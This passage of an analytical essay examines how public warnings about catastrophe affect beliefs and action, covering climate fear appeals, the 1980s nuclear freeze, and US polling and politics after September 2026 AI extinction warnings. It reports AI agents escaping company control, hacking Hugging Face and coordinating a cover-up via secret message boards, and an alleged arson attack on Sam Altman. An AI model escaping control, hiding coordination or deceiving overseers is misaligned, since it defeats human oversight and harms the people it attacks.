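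Other researchers disagree. Leite and colleagues cite an American Psychological Association investigation in which people with "eco-anxiety" were twice as likely as others to say they felt motivated to change their behaviour. They also cite Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia, who found no correlation between climate anxiety and behaviour. Feeling motivated is easier than changing, which could explain part of the disagreement. Researchers also use "anxiety" for anything from ordinary worry to distress that keeps people awake, which may have different effects.

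In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the emotions by analysing 418 British participants in Vlasceanu's trial, who had rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, including fear, dread, hope and helplessness. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, and people who felt more dread supported them less. The ten emotions together did not predict how many trees people planted. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread may be a very intense kind of fear, which would revive the old theory that moderate fear motivates people and extreme fear paralyses them.

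The paper's title claims more than the data can support. Participants rated their emotions after answering the policy questions and doing the tree-planting task, and they rated how they felt in general rather than about the climate. Fear and dread are also nearly the same thing, so the analysis depends on the unusual people who report a lot of one and little of the other. Finally, ten emotions and three outcomes gave 30 results. One or two of these would normally pass the usual significance test by chance, and three passed.

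The link between hope and action is also mixed. The psychologist Maria Ojala, whose work Leite and colleagues describe, distinguishes hope that collective action can limit climate change, which goes with doing more, from hope that the problem isn't serious, which goes with doing less. The model predicts the same pattern, because the first kind of hope raises *f* and the second lowers *p*.

Young people interviewed for *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people* suggested that both hopeful and bleak messages could discourage action. One, who had symptoms of depression, worried that after a hopeful message people would "feel like there is already hope" and be less inclined to change, which is a fear of free riding. Another, who had no such symptoms, said that seeing only bad news makes one wonder, "So why do I keep trying?", which is how fatalism might begin.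 Several of those with symptoms favoured frightening messages, so it would be wrong to assume that the most vulnerable listeners always want reassurance.

Many people feel fear and hope together. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, Mackay, Klas and colleagues (2026) asked 299 Australians what made them fearful about climate change and what made them hopeful. Of these, 288 expressed fear and 266 expressed hope, so at least 255 must have expressed both. The participants evidently had no trouble giving both answers, although the questions invited them.

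None of these surveys can show whether anxiety makes people act. It may, but campaigning could also make people anxious, because campaigners read more bad news than most people and see how slowly governments respond. Or caring deeply about nature may make people both more anxious and more active. The same problem arises with fatalism. Believing that nothing works may stop people from trying, but people who have never tried may also find the belief comforting, and distrust of government may separately lead people to expect failure and to avoid taking part.

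Experiments can settle the direction if they change one belief and leave the others alone. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a trial with 10,000 Americans that partly does this. Some participants would read scientists' projections of the damage from climate change, and others would read the same projections together with forecasts of economic and population growth. The researchers predicted that the damage projections alone would raise support for moderate measures, such as modest carbon taxes, and leave support for drastic ones, such as banning fossil fuels, unchanged. They expected that adding the growth forecasts would reduce support for drastic measures. The trial also measures whether participants keep a real bonus or use it to cut emissions. If the predictions are right, correcting an exaggerated sense of doom would make people less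 willing to accept drastic measures, the opposite of what one would expect if doom made people give up.

Some people carry on after they have lost hope, which the simple model can't explain. For *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, Zaremba, Kulesza and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 Poles who were very concerned about climate change. Some felt at times that the cause was lost, and described hopelessness, powerlessness and resignation. Some avoided the news, while others threw themselves into climate action, partly to manage their own feelings. Ten of the 40 were activists and another 13 worked on environmental matters, so the group was not typical of the public. But for people like them, acting has value even if it doesn't lower the risk. It may relieve guilt or bring them together with others who share their worry, and several interviewees felt joy and pride at protests.

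## What happened when whole countries were warned?

In the experiments described so far, a few hundred or a few thousand people saw a warning that the rest of the country did not. Twice, however, most of a country has heard one at about the same time. In the early 1980s, Americans heard about nuclear war from a protest movement, a group of scientists and a television film. In September 2026, they heard from employees of AI companies that AI might kill everyone. No similar country went unwarned, so it is hard to know what Americans would have thought and done without the warnings.

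### The freeze, the film and nuclear winter

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each could verify. The proposal, known as the freeze, gave frightened people something definite to ask for, and on 12 June 1982 up to a million of them marched in New York. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour by 278 votes to 149.

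One of the largest demonstrations in American history drew a million people, about 0.4% of the population, while polls put support for a nuclear freeze at roughly 70%. Only a tiny fraction of supporters turned up, so a small protest does not prove that a warning has failed.

Scientists added to the alarm in late 1983. In October, the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade* magazine that a nuclear war could chill the whole planet, and in December he and four colleagues published the calculations in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the land below, in many of their scenarios to between −15°C and −25°C. They called this nuclear winter, and it meant that people far from any target might starve.

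Other scientists soon disputed how severe the cold would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and estimated much milder cooling. Later modellers again found severe cooling. The public heard the frightening estimate first, and anyone who kept following the subject heard experts disagree about it for decades.

On 20 November 1983, between the publication of Sagan's article and the scientific paper, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After* to about 100 million people. The film follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City before and after a Soviet attack. By the end, many of the survivors are dying of radiation sickness. The film was closer to publicity than to a fear appeal, because it does not recommend any action to viewers. Straight afterwards, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who defended the government's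 policy, and broadcast a debate between Sagan, Henry Kissinger and others.

### How the film affected viewers

The broadcast did not cause the widespread panic that some people had predicted, nor did it turn large numbers of viewers against President Reagan's arms policy, as some of his supporters had feared. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, who reviewed the early research in 1985 and published a study of viewers in 1989, describe modest effects. The film made people less confident that they would survive a nuclear war and somewhat more inclined to say they would do something to prevent one. It did much less to change their opinions about weapons policy.

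The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman similarly found in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985) that people thought more about nuclear war after the broadcast, but their policy views changed little. They interviewed people before and after the broadcast, and took account of how much each person had read and heard about the film as well as whether they had watched it.

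This fits the experiments on fear appeals fairly well. A frightening film with no remedy changed how people saw the danger and perhaps what they intended to do, and there is no sign that it made viewers give up. But the studies could easily have missed an effect in either direction. People chose whether to watch, and those who already cared about nuclear war may have been more likely to watch. Interviewing the same people twice helps, because researchers can compare how much viewers and non-viewers changed, but the comparison is still imperfect. The film had weeks of publicity beforehand, so some people had probably begun to worry before their first interview, and many who missed the film heard about it at work the next day. Both problems would make the film's effect look smaller than it was.

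ABC showed the film across the whole country on the same night. The effect would have been much easier to measure if half the country had seen it a month early, because researchers could then have compared letters to Congress from the two halves.

The film also came too late to explain the freeze movement, since the New York march, the referendums and the House vote had already happened. If anything, the movement helped to create an audience for the film.

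### Why most people did nothing

In *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who were preparing to live through a nuclear war, and with the general public. Activists and survivalists both took the danger seriously enough to act. Activists tended to think a nuclear war could be prevented but not survived, while survivalists tended to think the reverse. Activists also felt a moral responsibility to do something.

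In the simple model, *p* is the risk and *f* is the fraction of it that a joint effort would remove. Survivalists believed that *p* was high and *f* was low. They didn't become passive, because they thought they could protect themselves alone, for example by storing food or building a shelter. A speaker who convinces people that a catastrophe is likely, but gives them no reason to think it can be prevented, may therefore produce survivalists as well as fatalists.

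The psychologist Susan Fiske's review of this and other research, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), found that the typical American thought a nuclear war would be horrific but not very likely, seldom worried about it, and supported a mutual freeze but did nothing to bring one about. This is understandable, because people with jobs and children had more immediate worries and little reason to think that one more letter would change Soviet or American policy. Activists thought about nuclear war more often than the majority and, unlike them, believed that ordinary citizens could influence the government.

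Campaigners may be right to concentrate on building up the belief that citizens have influence, but these comparisons can't establish that. Activism may produce the belief as well as result from it, since a person who joins a local group, meets a member of Congress and sees a freeze resolution pass will naturally come to think that citizens have influence. Fiske's account also leaves open how many of the inactive majority were worried. If most of them seldom thought about nuclear war, their inaction is poor evidence that fear paralyses people.

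### Did public pressure change arms control?

The case that protest changed American policy begins with Reagan's language. He had come to office as a critic of earlier arms agreements, but in April 1982, with the freeze campaign growing quickly, he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against it, "I'm with you." Talks on long-range weapons opened that June. Reagan had already proposed, in November 1981, after hundreds of thousands of people in Europe had marched against new American missiles, that both sides give up all their land-based medium-range missiles. Many people thought this was a publicity exercise because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Six years later it became the basis of a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives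 the protest movement much of the credit.

The case against is also strong. The freeze never became law, and the House released money for a new long-range missile, the MX, within weeks of voting for the freeze. The American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after *The Day After* aired, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range weapons. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. The treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, and by then the American movement had shrunk. Reagan also strongly disliked nuclear weapons, and this did not depend on marches.

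Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. A disarmament campaigner would have agreed about preventing war but might have objected to the deterrent. The same film could therefore lead viewers to opposite conclusions about whether to cut the number of missiles.

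Public pressure probably affected when the American government opened talks and how it spoke about nuclear war. It is much harder to show that the pressure produced the treaty, because that would require knowing what Reagan and Gorbachev would have agreed to without the protests.

### A week of warnings about AI

Americans had reasons to worry about AI before the warnings of September 2026 and before any researcher resigned. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) says investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part, using secret message boards to coordinate the attack and a cover-up. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their own agents.

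On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not be making that decision alone.

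Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right, and gave an estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He said he believed Anthropic was doing its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, then told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable".

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

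By 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed it. Trump, responding from Ireland, said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). By 14 September he was dismissing fears of imminent extinction as a "hoax", and he said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News, 2026, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*).

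Within a week, Americans had heard a warning from insiders, a request from the insiders' employers, and a flat denial from their president. Any later change in opinion would be the combined effect of all three and the news about rogue agents.

### What the pollsters asked

POLITICO commissioned an online poll of 2,064 adults that ran from 13 to 15 September, while Trump was still responding. It found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University asked a differently worded question later that month and found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

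| Poll | Question or choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrased) | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| POLITICO | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue it for the benefits? (paraphrased) | 48% pause, 31% continue |
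| Quinnipiac | What should American AI companies do? (four options, two shown here) | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety |

Neither of the first two questions measures whether people expect to die. A person can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while putting the chance at one in a thousand. A POLITICO poll respondent who is almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may mean only that it is technically possible. A "moderate" risk may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. Landymore (2026) reported the 63% under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which goes well beyond the result, since 26 of the 63 points come from people who chose "moderate".

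The Quinnipiac pollsters also didn't specify how AI would threaten survival. When they asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Some of the 73% were presumably thinking of terrorists or armies using AI, whereas Hubinger was warning mainly about AI acting by itself.

The third and fourth rows differ widely on how many people want to halt AI, probably because Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an option. Someone who wants slower progress will probably pick a pause if the only alternative is full speed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial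 intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Poll results depend on how people are recruited as well as how questions are worded. Quinnipiac telephones randomly generated numbers, while many online polls use panels that anybody can join, which may attract people who click carelessly or are atypical in other ways. Roser (2026) gives an extreme example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one poll of this kind, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Some caution is therefore needed when 17% of an online sample choose an answer like "almost certain", but so many people chose the milder options that careless clicking can't explain all the concern.

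### Did the warnings make people more worried?

Measuring the effect of the warnings requires answers to the same question from before and after, preferably from the same pollster. The best match is Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September, after the warnings, it was 53%.

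So the large rise came before anybody had heard of Coxon, and no detectable change followed the warnings. Quinnipiac interviewed about 1,400 people in March, and with samples of that size a change of three points could easily go unnoticed. People may also have become more worried about extinction without changing their minds about daily life, since someone can find AI useful at work and still fear where it is heading. Quinnipiac's question about survival would be a better test, but it needs an earlier result for comparison.

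The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov reported that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in 2023. The figure had fallen to 37% by March 2025 and was 43% three months later (YouGov, 2025). The June 2025 survey had a margin of error of about four points, so a six-point change between two surveys of that size is only just larger than chance would explain. Still, concern can evidently drift by several points within months without anything like the events of September 2026.

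YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a hint of what has happened since, by comparing answers to the same question in 2023 and in a recent poll. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed about the same among conservatives (45%, then 44%). The rise among liberals is large, but it took three years, and the recent poll may have been finished before Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports the widening gap between the parties. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

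Polls that used different questions can't reliably show a change in opinion. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, 37% of POLITICO's sample called the risk "significant" or "almost certain". This ten-point difference doesn't establish that warnings increased concern, because a risk can be significant without being likely, and the first poll covered only registered voters. Concern may have risen, but the wording could also account for the entire difference.

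The claim that belief rose in September is therefore much weaker than the headlines suggested. Pew found in June that 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. A warning has less room to change minds when most people are already worried.

### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

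*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the survey from May and June, which also asked voters to name their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two.

In the published figures, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, the share who ranked AI in their top two was about 5%. Rounding makes both shares approximate, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

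Indifference is only one possible explanation. Someone who can't pay the rent will name the cost of living, whatever they think about extinction. Others may have seen no candidate who offered a remedy, so their views on AI would have been little help in deciding how to vote. And some may not have believed their own answer very firmly, since giving it committed them to nothing. Fiske's typical American, who supported a freeze but did nothing about it, had much the same attitude.

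This survey was taken before the September warnings, so it shows what the public thought beforehand, not how it responded. PauseAI's small London protest of February 2026 doesn't show the response either, because it took place seven months before the warnings and in another country. Critics who say that the warnings changed beliefs but not behaviour need a count of letters, donations or marchers from both before and after September, which an opinion poll doesn't provide.

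### Bills, money and votes

Politicians responded more visibly than the public. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said that Congress should "pump the brakes" and require safeguards and a testing regime. Futrelle described a new round of demands for regulation in Washington. The public would apparently have welcomed regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails.

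The most drastic proposal, however, was announced before Coxon resigned, so it wasn't a response to him. It was a proposed ban on superintelligent AI from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the magazine *Reason* in November, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The warnings may have won the bill more attention, but it had not become law by early December.

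In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates from both parties campaigned. The candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are much closer to daily life than extinction. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

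Transformer also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. These results would be stronger evidence of public pressure if the two sides had backed similar candidates in similar places. In a year when one party won almost everywhere, a group could do well simply by backing more of that party's candidates. Campaign spending also differs from a march because a few rich donors can provide most of the money, so it can make a warning politically powerful without many people doing anything.

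Voters did act directly against the AI industry by opposing data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, Political Wire reported, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* says the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A few opponents may have had extinction in mind, but they talked mainly about utility bills, water and air pollution, which people can object to without believing in rogue superintelligence.

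The freeze referendums of 1982 were about nuclear weapons themselves, so a yes vote was a fairly direct response to the danger, but it could not bind Reagan or the Soviet government. The data-centre measures, by contrast, let voters restrict construction in their own town without relying on Washington, but no state held a referendum on extinction from AI in November 2026. According to Transformer, the new Congress is much more likely to pass strong AI legislation when it meets in January 2027, but any such law would need the signature of the president who called the fears a hoax.

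## What harm can a public warning do?

A warning can do harm even if nobody acts on it. Opponents say it could start a panic, discredit the people who give it, or make listeners miserable. They also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing and gives violent people a motive.

### Panic

Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied disasters from the 1950s, used "panic" to mean fear so acute that people lose self-control and flee without regard for anyone else. He found that this hardly ever happens. In fires, floods and explosions, most people look for their families, help their neighbours and leave in a fairly orderly way. He thought people panic only when they feel powerless and alone and believe they are about to be trapped.

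Officials often expect much worse. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that people in power can fear a panic, cause one, or panic themselves. They drew on many examples, including their research on the anthrax attacks of 2001, but called their argument "evocative, not definitive". The sociologist Kathleen Tierney's signs of elite panic include an obsession with looting and a willingness to act on rumour (Wikiwand, *Elite panic*). After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to switch from searching for survivors to dealing with looters.

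Fear of panic also leads officials to withhold information, as The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* argues. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Mayor Bill de Blasio urged New Yorkers to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, officials gave unclear and contradictory information, and many people concluded that the government was playing down the danger. The governor advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all, but about 144,000 people left. They drove away calmly enough, so this wasn't panic in Quarantelli's sense.

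All of these were local emergencies. A warning that AI might kill everyone within ten years gives people no reason to run anywhere tonight, so a stampede is even less likely. But Quarantelli's findings don't rule out a slower kind of overreaction. If I expect other people to empty the shops or the banks, it makes sense for me to get there first, so a run can start without anyone panicking.

The American authorities prepared for such a run in 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the year. The Federal Reserve ordered an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case people withdrew their savings, but no run took place. *The Day After* didn't cause a panic either. Two cases can't settle the matter, but fear of panic is a poor reason to keep quiet about a distant danger.

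### Ninety-nine quiet years

Loss of trust is a more serious worry, and the best evidence on it comes from tornadoes. In 2008 about three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12% to 29% more people. The obvious explanation is that residents had stopped taking shelter, although the study did not observe what they did.

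Later research is less clear. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for a 2019 paper. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Asking people what they do is a weaker test than counting deaths, but residents who don't notice false alarms are unlikely to become complacent because of them.

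In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes proved to be a false alarm. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, though a very high rate led to worse decisions. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. This suggests that people forgive a false alarm more easily if they knew the odds beforehand.

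Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but then they miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster who said forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years but they were using "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons told the newspaper there was merit in reducing false alarms, despite the risk of missing a storm. Forecasters who miss a tornado can learn from it and adjust the threshold, but nobody would be left to do that after an extinction.

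For a civilisational risk, a high rate of false alarms is unavoidable. If experts correctly put the chance of a disaster this year at 1%, the year will pass without one 99 times in 100. Suppose they issue one such warning every year, each about an independent danger. After 69 years, the chance that even one of the disasters has happened is:

1 − (0.99)⁶⁹ = 0.50

How much trust should the experts lose after a quiet year? Imagine a listener who thinks it equally likely that the experts are right about the 1% and that there is no danger at all. A quiet year had a 99% chance of happening if the experts are right, and was certain if they are wrong. The listener's confidence in them should therefore fall from 50% to:

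0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1) = 49.7%

After 20 quiet years, the listener's confidence in experts who put the yearly chance of disaster at 1% should still be about 45%. If the experts had said 90%, a single quiet year should have cut it to 9%. A quiet year is therefore strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain disaster, but hardly any evidence against a forecast of 1%. The danger is that people will remember only that somebody predicted the end of the world and it didn't end. People who warn of extinction also can't be vindicated, because nobody would survive to see that they were right.

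The calculation assumes that the warning itself changes nothing. If a warning leads people to remove the danger, it will look like a false alarm. Many twentieth-century programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the faults that remained caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received the wrong risk assessment for Down's syndrome.

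Many people concluded that the millennium bug had been a hoax or a waste of money. In a 2005 paper on the scare, the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, since the faults were real and some of the money was probably wasted.

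The programmers could at least set a computer's clock forward and see what failed, so they had evidence of the danger before they removed it. People who warn about nuclear war or AI can't run a test like that, so if they succeed, they may never be able to show that there was anything to prevent.

### Distress and changed plans

Many people say the prospect of catastrophe upsets them. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried, more than 45% said their feelings affected their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. Those who thought their government was failing to respond tended to be more distressed, so saying less about the danger might not have helped them.

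These figures describe feelings rather than illness. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) came closer to clinical evidence when they followed Finnish adolescents for five years and found that those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to show signs of a common mental disorder as young adults. But teenagers who are already prone to anxiety probably worry more about everything, including nuclear war, and it is difficult to adjust for that completely. Neither study shows that hearing a warning makes healthy people ill.

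On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct it. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Silver later analysed tweets by people in the area. The language became steadily more anxious during the alert and settled over the next day or two, though users who had been calm beforehand ended up slightly more anxious. If most people recover within days from being told that a missile is about to hit them, a newspaper article about a 1% risk seems unlikely to do much lasting damage to the average reader. It could still harm somebody who is already unwell, and averages would not show that.

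There is less evidence on whether fear of catastrophe changes people's plans. The economist Joel Slemrod (1990) compared saving in rich countries and found that people saved less where more of the public thought a world war was likely. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate tended to be about four points lower. Fear of war could explain this, since people have reason to spend money now if they may not live to spend it later, but countries also differ in many other ways that affect saving, including pensions and taxes.

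The evidence on AI warnings is mainly anecdotal. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he wasn't putting money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. The same year *Forbes* described a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly because she feared AI might kill everyone before she graduated. She went to work for an AI safety organisation. Both had spent far more time on the subject than most people who hear a warning, and the student may well have preferred the job to the degree.

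Changes as drastic as these make sense only for someone who thinks the risk is very high. A person who accepts Hubinger's figure of about 10% within a decade still has roughly a 90% chance of not dying in an AI catastrophe in that time, and so will probably need qualifications and savings. At 1%, there is almost no reason to change one's plans. Someone who stops saving after hearing either number has probably reclassified the danger from "safe" to "unsafe", as Sunstein describes, and forgotten the odds. A speaker could reduce this harm by saying plainly that people will most likely still need their pensions.

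### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms already known. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but feared that such warnings would obscure fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. *Nature* had made a similar complaint in the 2023 editorial that Price criticised.

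Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

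Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *present* harms, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
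|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it came very close to significance, but the effect did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. People were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In Study 3, participants rated these harms as more likely than existential risks, whichever headlines they had seen.

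The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking these experiments as proof that the charge is false. Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Someone can also be very worried about two things but have time to campaign about only one.

According to the psychological theory of a "finite pool of worry", people who become more worried about one danger worry less about others. The theory grew partly out of research on Argentine farmers, whose worry about the climate fell as their worry about politics rose. Researchers were able to test it better during the COVID-19 pandemic. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had not fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023),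 including Elke Weber, who had helped to develop the theory, found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry about it less.

It is therefore more plausible that warnings distract editors and legislators, who have limited space and time, than that they displace the public's other worries. The House of Lords seems to have had this in mind when, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it held that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It did not rule out catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't resolve that concern. The local votes of November 2026 are weak evidence against it, because Americans rejected data centres in nearly every town that voted, two months after the extinction warnings.

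None of this research addresses Ball's further objection that people who describe an AI model as having "gone rogue" may blame the machine for what its makers did. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI's model was able to break out and hack Hugging Face because engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet. A warning about uncontrollable AI could make people less inclined to ask who was responsible for controlling it. But it doesn't have to, and Coxon directly accused the companies when giving such a warning.

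### Violence

Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). They say that early on 10 April 2026 he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, which set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters with a jug of kerosene, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

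The police found a document on him that linked the attack to fear of extinction. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), one part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction" and discussed the risk AI poses to humanity. Another part called for further killings and gave the names and addresses of people who appeared to run or invest in AI companies.

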